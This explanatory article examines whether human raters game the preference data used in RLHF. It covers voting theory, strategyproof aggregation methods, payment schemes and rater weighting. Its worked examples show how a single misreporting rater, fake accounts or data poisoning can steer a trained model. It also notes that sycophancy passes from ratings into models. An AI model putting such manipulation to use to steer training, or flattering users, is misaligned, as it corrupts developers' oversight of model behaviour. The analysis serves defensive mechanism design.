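# Do people game the feedback that trains AI models? Strategic ratings and strategyproof preference learning

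## How ratings train a model, and what counts as gaming them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers adopted it because the qualities they want from a chatbot, such as tact or helpfulness, are hard to write down as a formula but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and is still one of several stages in training language models. Because people's choices influence the training, someone who cares how the model behaves could choose dishonestly to influence it more. Voting theorists have studied dishonest voting in elections for decades, and a smaller, more recent body of work applies their tools to AI.

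### From a choice to a trained model

Training of this kind starts from a model that can already follow instructions. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of many chatbots. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. Other comparisons depend on taste, and sensible people could pick either answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. One bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the other is warmer, sympathising first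 and then suggesting a single practice run.

The next step turns many such choices into a score. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the model means working backwards from choices to scores. If 88 of 100 raters choose the warm reply, a gap of about 2 makes that result most probable. As Liu and colleagues point out, the comparisons determine only the gaps, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. The fitted scorer is called the reward model. In practice,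 developers build it by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number, which lets it score answers that no rater has seen.

Last comes the policy, meaning the trained model's way of choosing outputs. A training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

where τ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty the policy can drift into odd answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Some newer methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly. Ratings steer the result there too.

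*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the Bradley-Terry formula as a model of a noisy or unreliable rater. Under the formula, an honest rater picks the answer she likes less 27 times in 100 when the gap is 1. The formula has no term for a rater who chooses strategically. Raters can also exaggerate, even though they only choose between two answers. Someone who mildly prefers warmth can pick the warm reply every time, which makes the fitted gap larger than her real one.

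Developers commonly pool everyone's comparisons into one reward model, which makes the process a kind of election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work which found that standard preference learning implicitly follows a voting rule called the Borda count, even where its designers meant to stay neutral. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. A well-known weakness of this rule is that a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. A rater could try the same thing by choosing against the rival in every comparison that includes it.

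### Who gives the feedback, and what they stand to gain

Paid raters produce the datasets behind the most popular language models. Lambert describes developers buying comparisons from data vendors in weekly batches, under long written instructions; a smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks. Raters work for a wage, so they have a reason to work fast and pass the vendor's checks, but little reason to care how the finished model behaves. They are also supposed to apply the developer's guidelines, which may differ from their own taste. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values.

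Users give feedback inside a product. ChatGPT has shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and many chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under replies. Companies differ in whether they train on these signals or only use them to compare models. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish such explicit feedback from implicit feedback, which developers infer from things people do for other reasons. Users have a motive that contractors mostly lack to steer the model toward what suits them, because they will keep using it.

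Public leaderboards such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) ask visitors to choose the better of two models' answers or declare a tie. Most visitors presumably vote out of curiosity. The companies whose models appear there have more at stake, since a high rank is good publicity. Developers also sometimes consult members of the public on the rules a model should follow, such as how it should handle a contested political subject. Like voters in a referendum, these people disagree with one another, and the result will apply to everybody.

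### When honesty is the best a rater can do

Suppose three raters must decide how blunt a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 2, 5 and 8, and each prefers a result closer to their own number. If the developer takes the mean, honest reports give 5. The third rater can move the mean closer to 8 by reporting 10, which raises it to about 5.67. The first rater has the same reason to report 0. If both exaggerate, the mean returns to 5, so neither gains anything, and the developer now believes that the raters want 0, 5 and 10.

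If the developer instead takes the median, the middle one of the three reports, honest reports again give 5. The third rater can't bring the result closer to 8 by misreporting, because any report of 5 or more leaves the median at 5 and a lower one pulls it down. The first rater can't improve his result by misreporting either, and the second already has the result he wants.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to RLHF. Each rater has a private reward function, and honest labels are choices drawn from it by the Bradley-Terry formula. A strategic rater labels as if she had a different reward function. The training method is strategyproof if doing so never raises her expected satisfaction with the resulting policy, measured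 by her true reward function. It is approximately strategyproof if she can gain at most a small, stated amount. The mean rating can meet this weaker standard when there are many raters. With 1,000 raters on a scale of 0 to 10, no single report moves the mean by more than 0.01.

Voting theorists call such misreporting "manipulation". In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh stress that this is a technical term and not a reproach. They still think manipulation does harm, because voters who know more about how others intend to vote cast more effective votes, people waste effort working out how to vote, and nobody learns how popular the options really were. Likewise, a developer who reads 0, 5 and 10 when the raters want 2, 5 and 8 doesn't learn what the raters really want.

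Why not simply use a strategyproof rule everywhere? The obstacle is a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite, independently, in 1975. It covers voting rules that always pick a single winner from three or more options and that allow voters to rank the options in any order whatever. Every such rule has at least one of three defects:

- one fixed voter always gets her first choice (the rule is dictatorial);
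- some option can never win, however people vote;
- in some situation a voter does better by misreporting.

Hardly anyone would accept either of the first two, so in practice the theorem means that reasonable rules sometimes give someone a reason to lie. Conitzer and Walsh illustrate this with plurality voting. There are three candidates, a, b and c, and ties go to the candidate first in the alphabet. One voter supports a, another supports b, and the third prefers c, then b, then a. If the third votes for c, there is a three-way tie and a, her least favourite, wins. If she votes for b, then b wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to show that making RLHF strategyproof reduces how well the policy serves the raters as a group.

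The theorem does not rule out the median in the bluntness example because it assumes that raters could hold any preferences. In the example, the options lay along a line, and each rater had one favourite point and liked options less the further they lay from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black, writing in 1948, with the discovery that the median is strategyproof in this setting. Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) showed which other rules are possible. Where people report only their favourite point, every strategyproof and efficient rule that treats all voters alike is a median with some fixed ballots added, fewer of them than there are voters. A cautious developer could, for example, add two fixed ballots at 3. The reports 2, 5 and 8 would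 then give a result of 3, and still nobody could gain by lying.

Raters can game the median when their preferences have more than one peak. Suppose the third rater likes a brutal critic best, at 9, would accept a gentle one at 1 or 2, and hates anything in between. If he honestly reports 9, the median is 5, which is about the worst result for him. If he reports 1, the median falls to 2, and he is better off. It also matters that the options lie on a single line. Moulin called the extension to two dimensions a difficult goal, and a reward model works with far more than two. Liu and colleagues list language models that represent each answer by anything from 768 to 12,288 numbers. The theory of RLHF has to address how much of the median's protection against gaming remains in that setting.

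### Five explanations for a bad rating

A developer who finds a rating that looks wrong can't tell from the rating alone what caused it. It could have at least five different causes, and people have called most of them manipulation.

The theory is about strategic misreporting, in which a person reports something other than her own preference so that the trained model ends up closer to that preference. The third rater does this when she reports 10. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might, for example, misreport systematically to reinforce narratives they favour.

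Low-effort raters aren't trying to steer the model. They click at random or let an AI tool answer to save time. Random clicks mostly weaken the signal. If the true gap in score between two answers is 2 and a fifth of the labels are coin flips, the higher-scoring answer wins about 80% of comparisons instead of 88%, and the fitted gap shrinks to about 1.4. The order of the two answers stays the same. A lazy habit, such as always picking the longer answer, does more damage because its errors all favor the same kind of answer. A strategyproof rule would not help in either case. It guarantees that raters can't get a model they prefer by rating dishonestly, but these raters don't care how the model turns out, and reading the answers carefully takes time.

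A saboteur does care about the result, and wants the model to be worse. Suppose the third rater privately thinks 8 is right but has fallen out with his employer and reports 0. The median drops from 5 to 2, further from the 8 he thinks is right. Strategyproofness means only that a rater can't bring the result closer to what he thinks is right by misreporting, so it doesn't deter a rater who wants to move it further away.

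Poisoning means inserting false or hostile data to plant a chosen behaviour in a model. The attacker need not be a rater and can submit more than one report. If the third rater opens two extra accounts and reports 8 from each, the five reports are 2, 5, 8, 8 and 8, and the median rises from 5 to 8. Strategyproofness is defined for one person submitting one report, so it does not cover fake accounts. Researchers who study poisoning typically assume that an attacker has corrupted some fraction of the data. Some assume he can only flip preferences, while others assume he can also alter the outputs being compared. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish that work from their own because it aims to learn well from corrupted data, while theirs aims to remove the reason to misreport.

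The fifth explanation is that the rating was sincere but still misleading. People often like answers that agree with them, and Lambert lists this sycophancy among the biases that pass from preference data into models, along with a taste for long answers and for certain formatting. If all three raters honestly prefer the flattering reply, the mean, the median and any other sensible rule for combining their ratings will favor it.

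### Four questions for any reported case

The five explanations call for different remedies, so it matters which of them fits. Four questions sort most cases.

1. Did anyone report something other than their own judgement? For a paid rater the relevant judgement is which answer is better under the guidelines, so following a guideline she dislikes is not a misreport. Odd ratings alone settle little, given how often honest raters contradict themselves under the Bradley-Terry formula. An admission, a record of coordination or a strong statistical pattern is much better evidence.

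2. For what purpose? The same false click can serve a wage, a grudge, a company's rank or a wish to change the model, and only the last of these makes it strategic misreporting.

3. Did a trained model measurably change? A false rating may never reach one. Lambert expects buyers to throw out a good part of the early batches in a data contract because of poor quality, and thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of preference data never reaches a final model. Votes and thumbs may serve only to compare models that already exist.

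4. Would a strategyproof rule have removed the reason to misreport? It could do so only for people who wanted something from the model's behaviour and shaded their reports to get it. Where the reason was money or spite, the developer would have needed spot checks, identity checks or different pay, whatever rule combined the reports.

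## The theorem that one strategic rater can spoil a trained model

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in a simplified version of RLHF, a single strategic rater can push the policy's value to the raters as a group almost to zero. They also show that any method that removes the incentive to lie will, in the worst case, lose most of the value the group could have had. They propose a way to avoid this loss, but it depends on a strong assumption about what the model can learn to do.

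### The raters in the model

The developer gives each of k raters n comparisons and fixes these in advance, so raters choose the labels but not the questions. The developer can also describe every answer by d numbers, called features, which might measure length, warmth or accuracy. A rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features:

reward = (weight 1 × feature 1) + … + (weight d × feature d)

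Raters differ only in their weights, which can be negative and are capped in size. A rater judges a policy by the average reward she would get from its answers. Social welfare is the average of that figure over all k raters.

A strategic rater picks a false set of weights before she starts and keeps to it throughout. Kleine Buening and colleagues deliberately don't let her go back and flip single labels, because she could then correct labels that had randomly gone against her own taste, and removing noise this way is hard to tell apart from lying. In earlier work by Hao and Duan, raters tried to influence the estimated reward function. Kleine Buening and colleagues' raters care about the final policy, which is closer to what a real person with an agenda would want.

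### One liar against ten honest raters

Kleine Buening and colleagues test two recent methods. Pessimistic Social Welfare, by Zhong and colleagues (2024), fits separate weights for each rater and picks the policy with the highest total reward after a deduction for uncertainty. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), picks the policy that is best for its least satisfied rater.

The first method can fail with only two raters. Suppose one cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. The model can learn a balanced style, with 0.5 of each, or a curt style, with 0.75 of brevity and no warmth. If both raters are honest, the balanced style wins with a total of 1 to 0.75, and the first rater gets 0.5. If she pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, her reported score for the balanced style falls to 0 and its total to 0.5. The curt style then wins, and she gets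 0.75. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if the other rater gives brevity and warmth a weight of 0.5 each, because the liar then appears to be the least satisfied rater under the balanced style.

The more alarming example needs a feature that nobody cares about. With simple numbers put into the proof, it runs as follows. Ten raters care only about accuracy and an eleventh cares only about metric units, each with a weight of 1. Nobody minds whether answers rhyme. The model can learn just two policies:

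| Policy | Accuracy | Metric units | Rhyme | Honest total | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| Rhyming | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 9.95 |

If everyone is honest, the accurate policy wins easily and the eleventh rater gets nothing. So he claims to care only about rhyme, with a weight of 10, because exaggerating his love of metric units would not help him much when even the rhyming policy offers so little of them. The rhyming policy now wins narrowly. He gains 0.1, and the other ten lose everything. Shrinking the 0.1 brings the true value of the winning policy as close to zero as one likes.

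One liar can outweigh ten people here only because the cap on weights is ten times their honest weights. For any number of raters k, the proof sets each honest weight at the cap divided by k − 1, so the honest raters' combined weight equals the most that one rater can have. With 1,001 raters, the cap would have to be 1,000 times an honest weight. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater with a weight of 1 on accuracy picks the more accurate answer 73% of the time when the answers differ by one unit. A weight of 10 raises that to 99.995%, so a liar with a weight of 10 on rhyme in practice picks the rhyming answer every time. Larger weights always fit such labels better, so the weight he ends up with depends on the cap that the developer chose.

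Had the ten honest raters been as consistent as the liar, their weights would also have been near the cap and he could not have matched them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes a related point more generally. Noisy choice gives raters an extra way to manipulate the policy by adjusting how often they pick each answer, and the distortion behind it shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive. (That does not rule out other ways to gain by lying.)

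The example also depends on having only two policies to choose from. If the model could learn to give accurate answers in rhyme, it would satisfy the ten honest raters and also fit the liar's false report, so the lie would do the honest raters almost no harm. Some qualities of an answer, such as brevity and detail, are incompatible, but a developer rarely has to choose between an excellent policy and one that nearly everybody finds worthless.

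### Why strategyproofness can cost nearly everything

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable social welfare, where k is the number of raters. That limit is 10% with ten raters and 0.1% with a thousand.

The proof turns any election with k voters into a training problem. Each voter becomes a rater, and each candidate becomes a possible answer to a single prompt, with its own feature. A rater's favourite answer is worth 1 to her, her second choice is worth slightly less than 1, and every other answer is worth close to 0. The answer that the training method selects for these raters wins the election. If the method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies.

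That leaves two possibilities, and both can produce bad results. The method may always follow one fixed rater. If all the others rank her favourite last and her second choice first, the method picks an answer worth about 1 in total when her second choice was worth nearly k. Alternatively, the method may only ever select from two fixed answers. If all raters find both nearly worthless, the total is close to zero. More data would not help in either case, because the loss comes from the rule and would remain even if the developer knew every rater's weights exactly.

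Kleine Buening and colleagues say the theorem also covers methods that pick answers partly by lottery, which matters because a trained language model's outputs are random. For these methods, they use a theorem that Gibbard published in 1978. As they state it, every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of rules that follow a fixed rater and rules that choose between two fixed answers. In their hard case, each rater has a favourite answer that nobody else values, but all the raters share the same second choice. Following any one rater yields a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would yield nearly k. A rule that chooses between two fixed answers rarely picks the shared one if many answers could fill that role.

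This last step has a gap in the March 2025 preprint. A method that draws a rater at random and tosses a coin between her two favourite answers fits neither description, yet nobody gains by lying to it, because naming a worse answer only makes the coin toss worse for the rater. In the hard case, this method selects the shared second choice half the time. With ten raters it achieves about 5.5 out of 10, while the proof puts the limit at about 1. The hard case can easily be changed to cover lotteries of this sort. Each rater is given 99 private favourites, all worth nearly 1, and the shared answer is put in hundredth place. A lottery that gave lower-ranked answers better odds than higher-ranked ones would reward lying, so the shared answer's chance is at most 1 in 100. The limit of 1/k therefore seems sound for randomised policies when the number of possible answers is large, though the published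 argument needs the extra step.

The theorem describes a worst case, which may not arise in practice. If the raters broadly agree, a method that follows any one of them loses little. The loss approaches (k − 1)/k only when the method follows a rater who wants something no one else values. Even then, choosing the rater at random achieves at least 1/k of the optimum on average, as long as no one's reward is negative, so this rule attains the theorem's limit.

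### Taking the median of every weight

The impossibility result allows raters any preferences and the developer any menu of policies. Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the menu and then return to the median, the rule that protected the three raters who disagreed about bluntness. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable.)

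1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's labels.
2. Draw a region around each fitted set that very probably contains the weights the rater reported. More labels make the region smaller.
3. Go through the features one at a time and take the median of the raters' weights. Since the weights are uncertain, do this for every combination of values within the regions, which gives a whole set of possible medians.
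4. Score each policy by the lowest value it has under any of those medians, and choose the policy with the highest such score.

The last step makes the method pessimistic. It avoids policies that look good only because the labels say little about them.

The restriction on the menu is that the average feature values of the available policies must fill a box, or "hyperrectangle", so the model can turn each feature up or down without affecting the others. The best policy for the median weights is then as warm as possible if the median weight on warmth is positive, and as cold as possible if it is negative. Because only the sign of each weight matters, training becomes a series of yes-or-no votes, one per feature, and majority voting between two options gives nobody a reason to lie.

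Suppose three raters put weights of −0.5, 0.2 and 1 on warmth. The median is 0.2, so the model becomes as warm as possible. If the rater who dislikes warmth reports −100 instead, the median is still 0.2. He could change it only by pretending to like warmth, which would either leave the model unchanged or make it worse for him. The rhyming trick also fails, because ten of the eleven raters give rhyme a weight of 0, so the median is 0 whatever the eleventh reports.

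The method would be exactly strategyproof if raters could report their weights directly. But it estimates the weights from noisy labels, so a rater who slightly likes warmth might get a fitted weight just below zero. She can guard against that error by exaggerating, which leaves her a small reason to misreport. Such exaggeration does little harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their guarantee for social welfare still holds, because exaggerating helps the method get the direction of raters' preferences right.

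The box is a strong assumption. It rules out the rhyming example, where the model could not be accurate without giving up rhyme. Real features also conflict, since a reply can't be both very short and very thorough. The algorithm also omits the penalty that normally keeps a policy close to the starting model. With that penalty, a larger weight would push the policy further, so the size of the weight would matter again. The middle rater in the warmth example could then report 10 instead of 0.2, which would raise the median to 1 and give her a warmer model than an honest report would.

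### How much data the guarantees need

The most a rater can gain by lying to the Pessimistic Median of MLEs is, with high probability, roughly proportional to

√(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons that each rater labels. With 10 features and 1,000 comparisons per rater, this comes to 0.1. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that is a useful limit. With 4,096 features, a plausible size for the list of numbers inside a language model, the same 1,000 comparisons give about 2, and a guarantee that no one can gain more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 1 guarantees nothing. Getting back to 0.1 would take 409,600 comparisons from every rater.

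These figures leave out two multipliers. One is a constant that grows very fast with the largest possible reward, and includes a factor of about 150 when that reward is 5. The other measures how well a rater's comparisons cover what any available policy might do. Guarantees for ordinary RLHF need good coverage only of the best policy, but here the comparisons have to be informative about every available policy, because a rater who lies might pull the model towards any of them.

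Kleine Buening and colleagues also limit how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. Without the same multipliers, the limit is

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Adding raters shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. With 10 features, 100 raters and 1,000 comparisons each, the terms are about 0.3 and 10. Each of the 100 raters would have to label ten million comparisons to get the second term down to 0.1. Both formulas are upper limits, so the method may do far better in practice. The March 2025 preprint contains no experiments to test this, and the abstract that Kleine Buening and colleagues published later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, mentions none.

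The first term has a further problem. It assumes that the median of the raters' weights approaches their average as more raters join, which is true when the weights spread evenly around the average and false when they are lopsided. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, while the poorer minority badly need to know about it. Suppose 80 of 100 students put a weight of −0.1 on this information and 20 put a weight of 5 on it. The average is 0.92, so including the information raises social welfare, but the median is −0.1, so the median rule removes it. Adding more students in the same proportions would not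 change this.

### Ordinary RLHF as a Borda count

Both of the methods that one lying rater could spoil fit separate weights to each rater, whereas developers commonly pool all the comparisons and fit a single reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this pooled model ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would, given unlimited data and pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random.

This happens because the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If all pairs come up equally often, an answer with more wins must have a higher score. An answer gets one win for every rival that a rater ranks below it, and the total across raters is its Borda count. The Pell Grant information loses here as well, because a comparison records which answer a student preferred, but not how badly she needed it.

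The incentive to lie comes with the voting rule. Take three raters and four answers. Two raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to D. The third prefers B to A, A to C and C to D. Honest labels make A the winner by 8 points to 7. The third rater can change that by reporting the order B, C, D, A:

| Answer | Points if all are honest | Points if the third rater lies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 |
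| B | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| C | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| D | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

B now wins by 7 to 6. He needs only two false labels, C over A and D over A, since he would have chosen B over A anyway.

He has to guess correctly what the others think. Suppose that one of them ranks the answers A, C, B, D and the other C, A, B, D. If he is honest, his second choice, A, wins with 7 points to C's 6. If he tells the same lie as before, his third choice, C, wins with 7 points to A's 5. The developer's choice of comparisons matters too. If raters only ever saw A next to B, he would have no useful lie to tell.

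Siththaranjan and colleagues did run experiments, but on honest disagreement. They used a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful of two replies and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful reply for 3.7% of these prompts, while one trained on all the labels preferred it for 25.1%. Their remedy is to predict a spread of scores for each reply and judge the reply by the low end. The better of two versions reduced the figure to 13.4%. These results show that pooling ratings can do damage even when raters are honestly following different instructions.

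### What the papers cite for strategic raters

The theory papers usually introduce strategic raters with a citation, so those citations are a natural place to look for evidence that a rater has done this.

Kleine Buening and colleagues cite three works for the claim that people may have incentives to manipulate their feedback. One is a survey of the open problems of RLHF by Casper and colleagues. The other two are by Hartmann and colleagues, on the political orientation of ChatGPT, and by Santurkar and colleagues, on whose opinions language models reflect. A model's leaning to the left is not evidence that anybody misreported, since it could come from raters who honestly expressed left-leaning views or from the text the model learned from before any rater saw it. For the claim that strategic behaviour can distort alignment, they cite one work on poisoning medical language models and another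 on exploiting quantization, a way of compressing models to run on cheaper hardware. Judging by their titles, neither is about raters. If any of the five reports a real case of strategic rating, it is probably the survey, which would have taken it from another source.

They also cite Siththaranjan and colleagues, who derive the incentive to misreport under the Borda count from their own theorem and a 1998 work on voting by Michael Dummett. Siththaranjan and colleagues' abstract mentions resulting vulnerabilities in the deployment of RLHF, but their discussion of misreporting gives no example of a deployed system in which a rater exploited one.

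Later papers build on these two. An and Du list robustness to strategic manipulation among the open problems of their field, and cite Siththaranjan and colleagues as showing that preference learning works like a Borda count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic and ideologically motivated labelers among the hazards of collecting feedback. The works it discusses there are Kleine Buening and colleagues' paper, a proposal by Sun and colleagues for combining several reward models, and older payment schemes for drawing out honest opinions. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan write in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* that careless or dishonest reporting can significantly undermine feedback, which is surely right but only describes what could happen.

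*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) has the strongest wording, stating that "recent studies find" that selfish workers may misreport to increase their influence or their pay. It cites four references, but later describes three of them as proposals for paying workers in ways that make honesty worthwhile. Such proposals assume that workers are strategic, so they can't be cited as findings that workers are.

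None of these passages cites a specific rater, vendor or dataset. The theorems concern what a rater could gain by rating strategically, so they would hold even if every rater were honest. But the repeated citations can give readers the impression that researchers have shown that raters do this, when they have shown only that raters have an incentive to.

### What a real rater would have to know and control

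The theorems also assume that the liar has a good deal of knowledge and power. Several things would have to be true for a real rater to be in the position of the man who pretends to love rhymes.

- She knows what she wants from the finished model, and her wishes stay put while she labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) disputes that raters can generally meet even this condition.
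- She will use the model or otherwise care how it behaves after her contract ends.
- She knows which features the reward model can pick up, and which of them the other raters ignore.
- She knows what policies are within the model's reach. The rhyming trick works only because rhyme and metric units happen to come together.
- She can predict roughly how the others will label, and she knows how the developer combines the reports. Without that, a lie can backfire, as it did with the four answers.
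- Her labels carry enough weight to change the result. The methods that fit weights to each rater separately give her a full share by design, whereas in a large pool her labels are a tiny fraction of the data.
- She can label hundreds of comparisons by a false standard without failing a quality check.

A contractor who sees two answers at a time, and never learns who else is rating them or what the developer does with the labels, could hardly carry out either of the worked examples. But a rater can tell a cruder lie without knowing anything about the other raters. If she mildly prefers answers that suit her politics, she can choose them every time. When a developer averages weights and the features don't interfere with one another, exaggerating a real preference can never make the result worse for her. She would still need to care about the result, get past the checks and supply enough labels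 to affect it.

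## Payments, track records and random draws as protection against misreporting

The median method discourages exaggeration by largely ignoring how strongly raters feel. For the same reason, it fails the students who need to know about the Pell Grant. A developer who wants strength of feeling to count needs another way to discourage exaggeration, such as charging people for their influence. The developer can also give more influence to raters whose past reports proved accurate, or assign influence at random, with odds that no report can change.

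### Charging people for their effect on others

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that trains one shared model for several paying groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city. These groups want similar things from a model and would find separate ones too expensive. Each group submits a reward model and reports how many members it has. The platform trains the shared model to maximize total reward across all members, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

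Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying. If it sees at least some value in every answer, it can understate the value of the one it likes least, and the trained model will give that answer less often. Sun and colleagues prove that this helps the group whatever the others report, so the group doesn't need the knowledge about other raters that the rhyming trick required.

Their remedy is a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, in which each participant pays for the loss her report causes everyone else. Suppose two doctors, Ana and Ben, share a model that drafts letters to patients. The model can learn one of three writing styles, and the table shows how much each style is worth to each doctor, in dollars per month.

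| Style | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Medium | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Detailed | 10 | 50 | 60 |

If both report honestly, the platform picks the medium style. Without Ana, it would have picked detailed letters, which are worth $50 to Ben, while medium ones are worth $30 to him. Her report costs him $20, so she pays $20. Medium letters are worth $50 to her, which leaves her a net gain of $30. Without Ben, the platform would have picked brief letters, which are worth $60 to Ana, so Ben pays the $10 she loses.

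Suppose Ana claims that medium letters are worth only $30 to her. Their total falls to $60, and the brief style wins with $70. She gets letters worth $10 more to her, but her bill rises to $40, the difference between the $50 Ben could have had and the $10 his letters are now worth to him. She ends up $20 ahead instead of $30.

No other lie would help her either. Whichever style the platform picks, Ana's net benefit in dollars is

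her value + Ben's value − 50

and the 50 depends only on Ben's report. She therefore does best when the platform maximises the sum of her true value and Ben's reported value, which is what it does if she is honest. Sun and colleagues extend the argument to any number of groups and include the training penalty in the calculation. They show that an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. They also show that, with commonly used penalties, any other payment that makes honesty the best choice must equal this one plus an amount that the group's own report can't affect. The argument needs an objective that adds up people's rewards, so it does not work for MaxMin-RLHF.

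The payments are not designed to cover the cost of training. If Ana and Ben both preferred brief letters, neither report would change the outcome and neither doctor would pay anything. Collusion is a more serious weakness. Suppose a third doctor, Carla, shares Ana's taste, and Ana and Carla each claim that brief letters are worth $1,000 to them. The platform would choose brief letters with only one of these claims, so neither doctor has to pay.

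Calculating the bills takes a lot of compute because each one requires a training run that leaves out the group being billed. With ten groups, the platform would need eleven runs, including the main one. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The platform can reuse intermediate versions of the model saved during the main run. This requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee, because a group's own report has influenced those versions. Or it can stop the additional runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can result in the platform owing a group money.

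Sun and colleagues tried the payments on Llama-2 7B, a small open model, with two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless replies and the other wanted funny ones. The researchers blended two specialised models in various proportions and used the training rule to choose a blend. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its differences from the other group got a blend it liked better, but its bill rose by more than the improvement was worth. The test confirms that the payments work as intended on a real model, but it can't show whether customers would lie without them, because the researchers chose the lies themselves.

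This scheme is for buyers of a shared model and would make little sense for hired raters. A contractor who doesn't care how the model turns out would honestly report that all answers are equally good, so her bill would be zero and the developer would learn nothing from her. Paying raters to work carefully is a separate problem. The rule also requires a complete reward model from each participant, and Sun and colleagues leave to future work the case where groups supply only comparisons.

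### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, think that payments would be awkward to administer, and reward raters with influence instead. Training runs in rounds, perhaps one a week. In each round, raters look at pairs of answers and state a probability that answer A is the better one. The developer averages these reports using each rater's current weight, trains the model, releases it, and learns from customers which answer they preferred. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

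1 − α × (average squared error)

where α is a small number that sets the speed of adjustment. The error is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if customers preferred A and 0 if they preferred B.

Suppose a rater believes there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer A. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. It would be 0.25 if she reported 0.5, and 0.30 if she claimed to be certain. The honest report has the lowest expected error. For five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. If all her beliefs were like this one, after 100 rounds she would have about three times as much expected weight if she reported honestly as if she always claimed to be certain.

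The formula matters, because some reasonable-looking ones reward exaggeration. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan's 2026 follow-up, gives an example in which a worker gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.6 can expect a weight of 0.3 if he reports that honestly, but 0.6 if he reports 0.8.

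Hao and Duan also limit how much worse the weighted average can do than the single most accurate rater. Over T rounds with N raters, the total extra squared error is at most

3 × √(T × ln N / 2)

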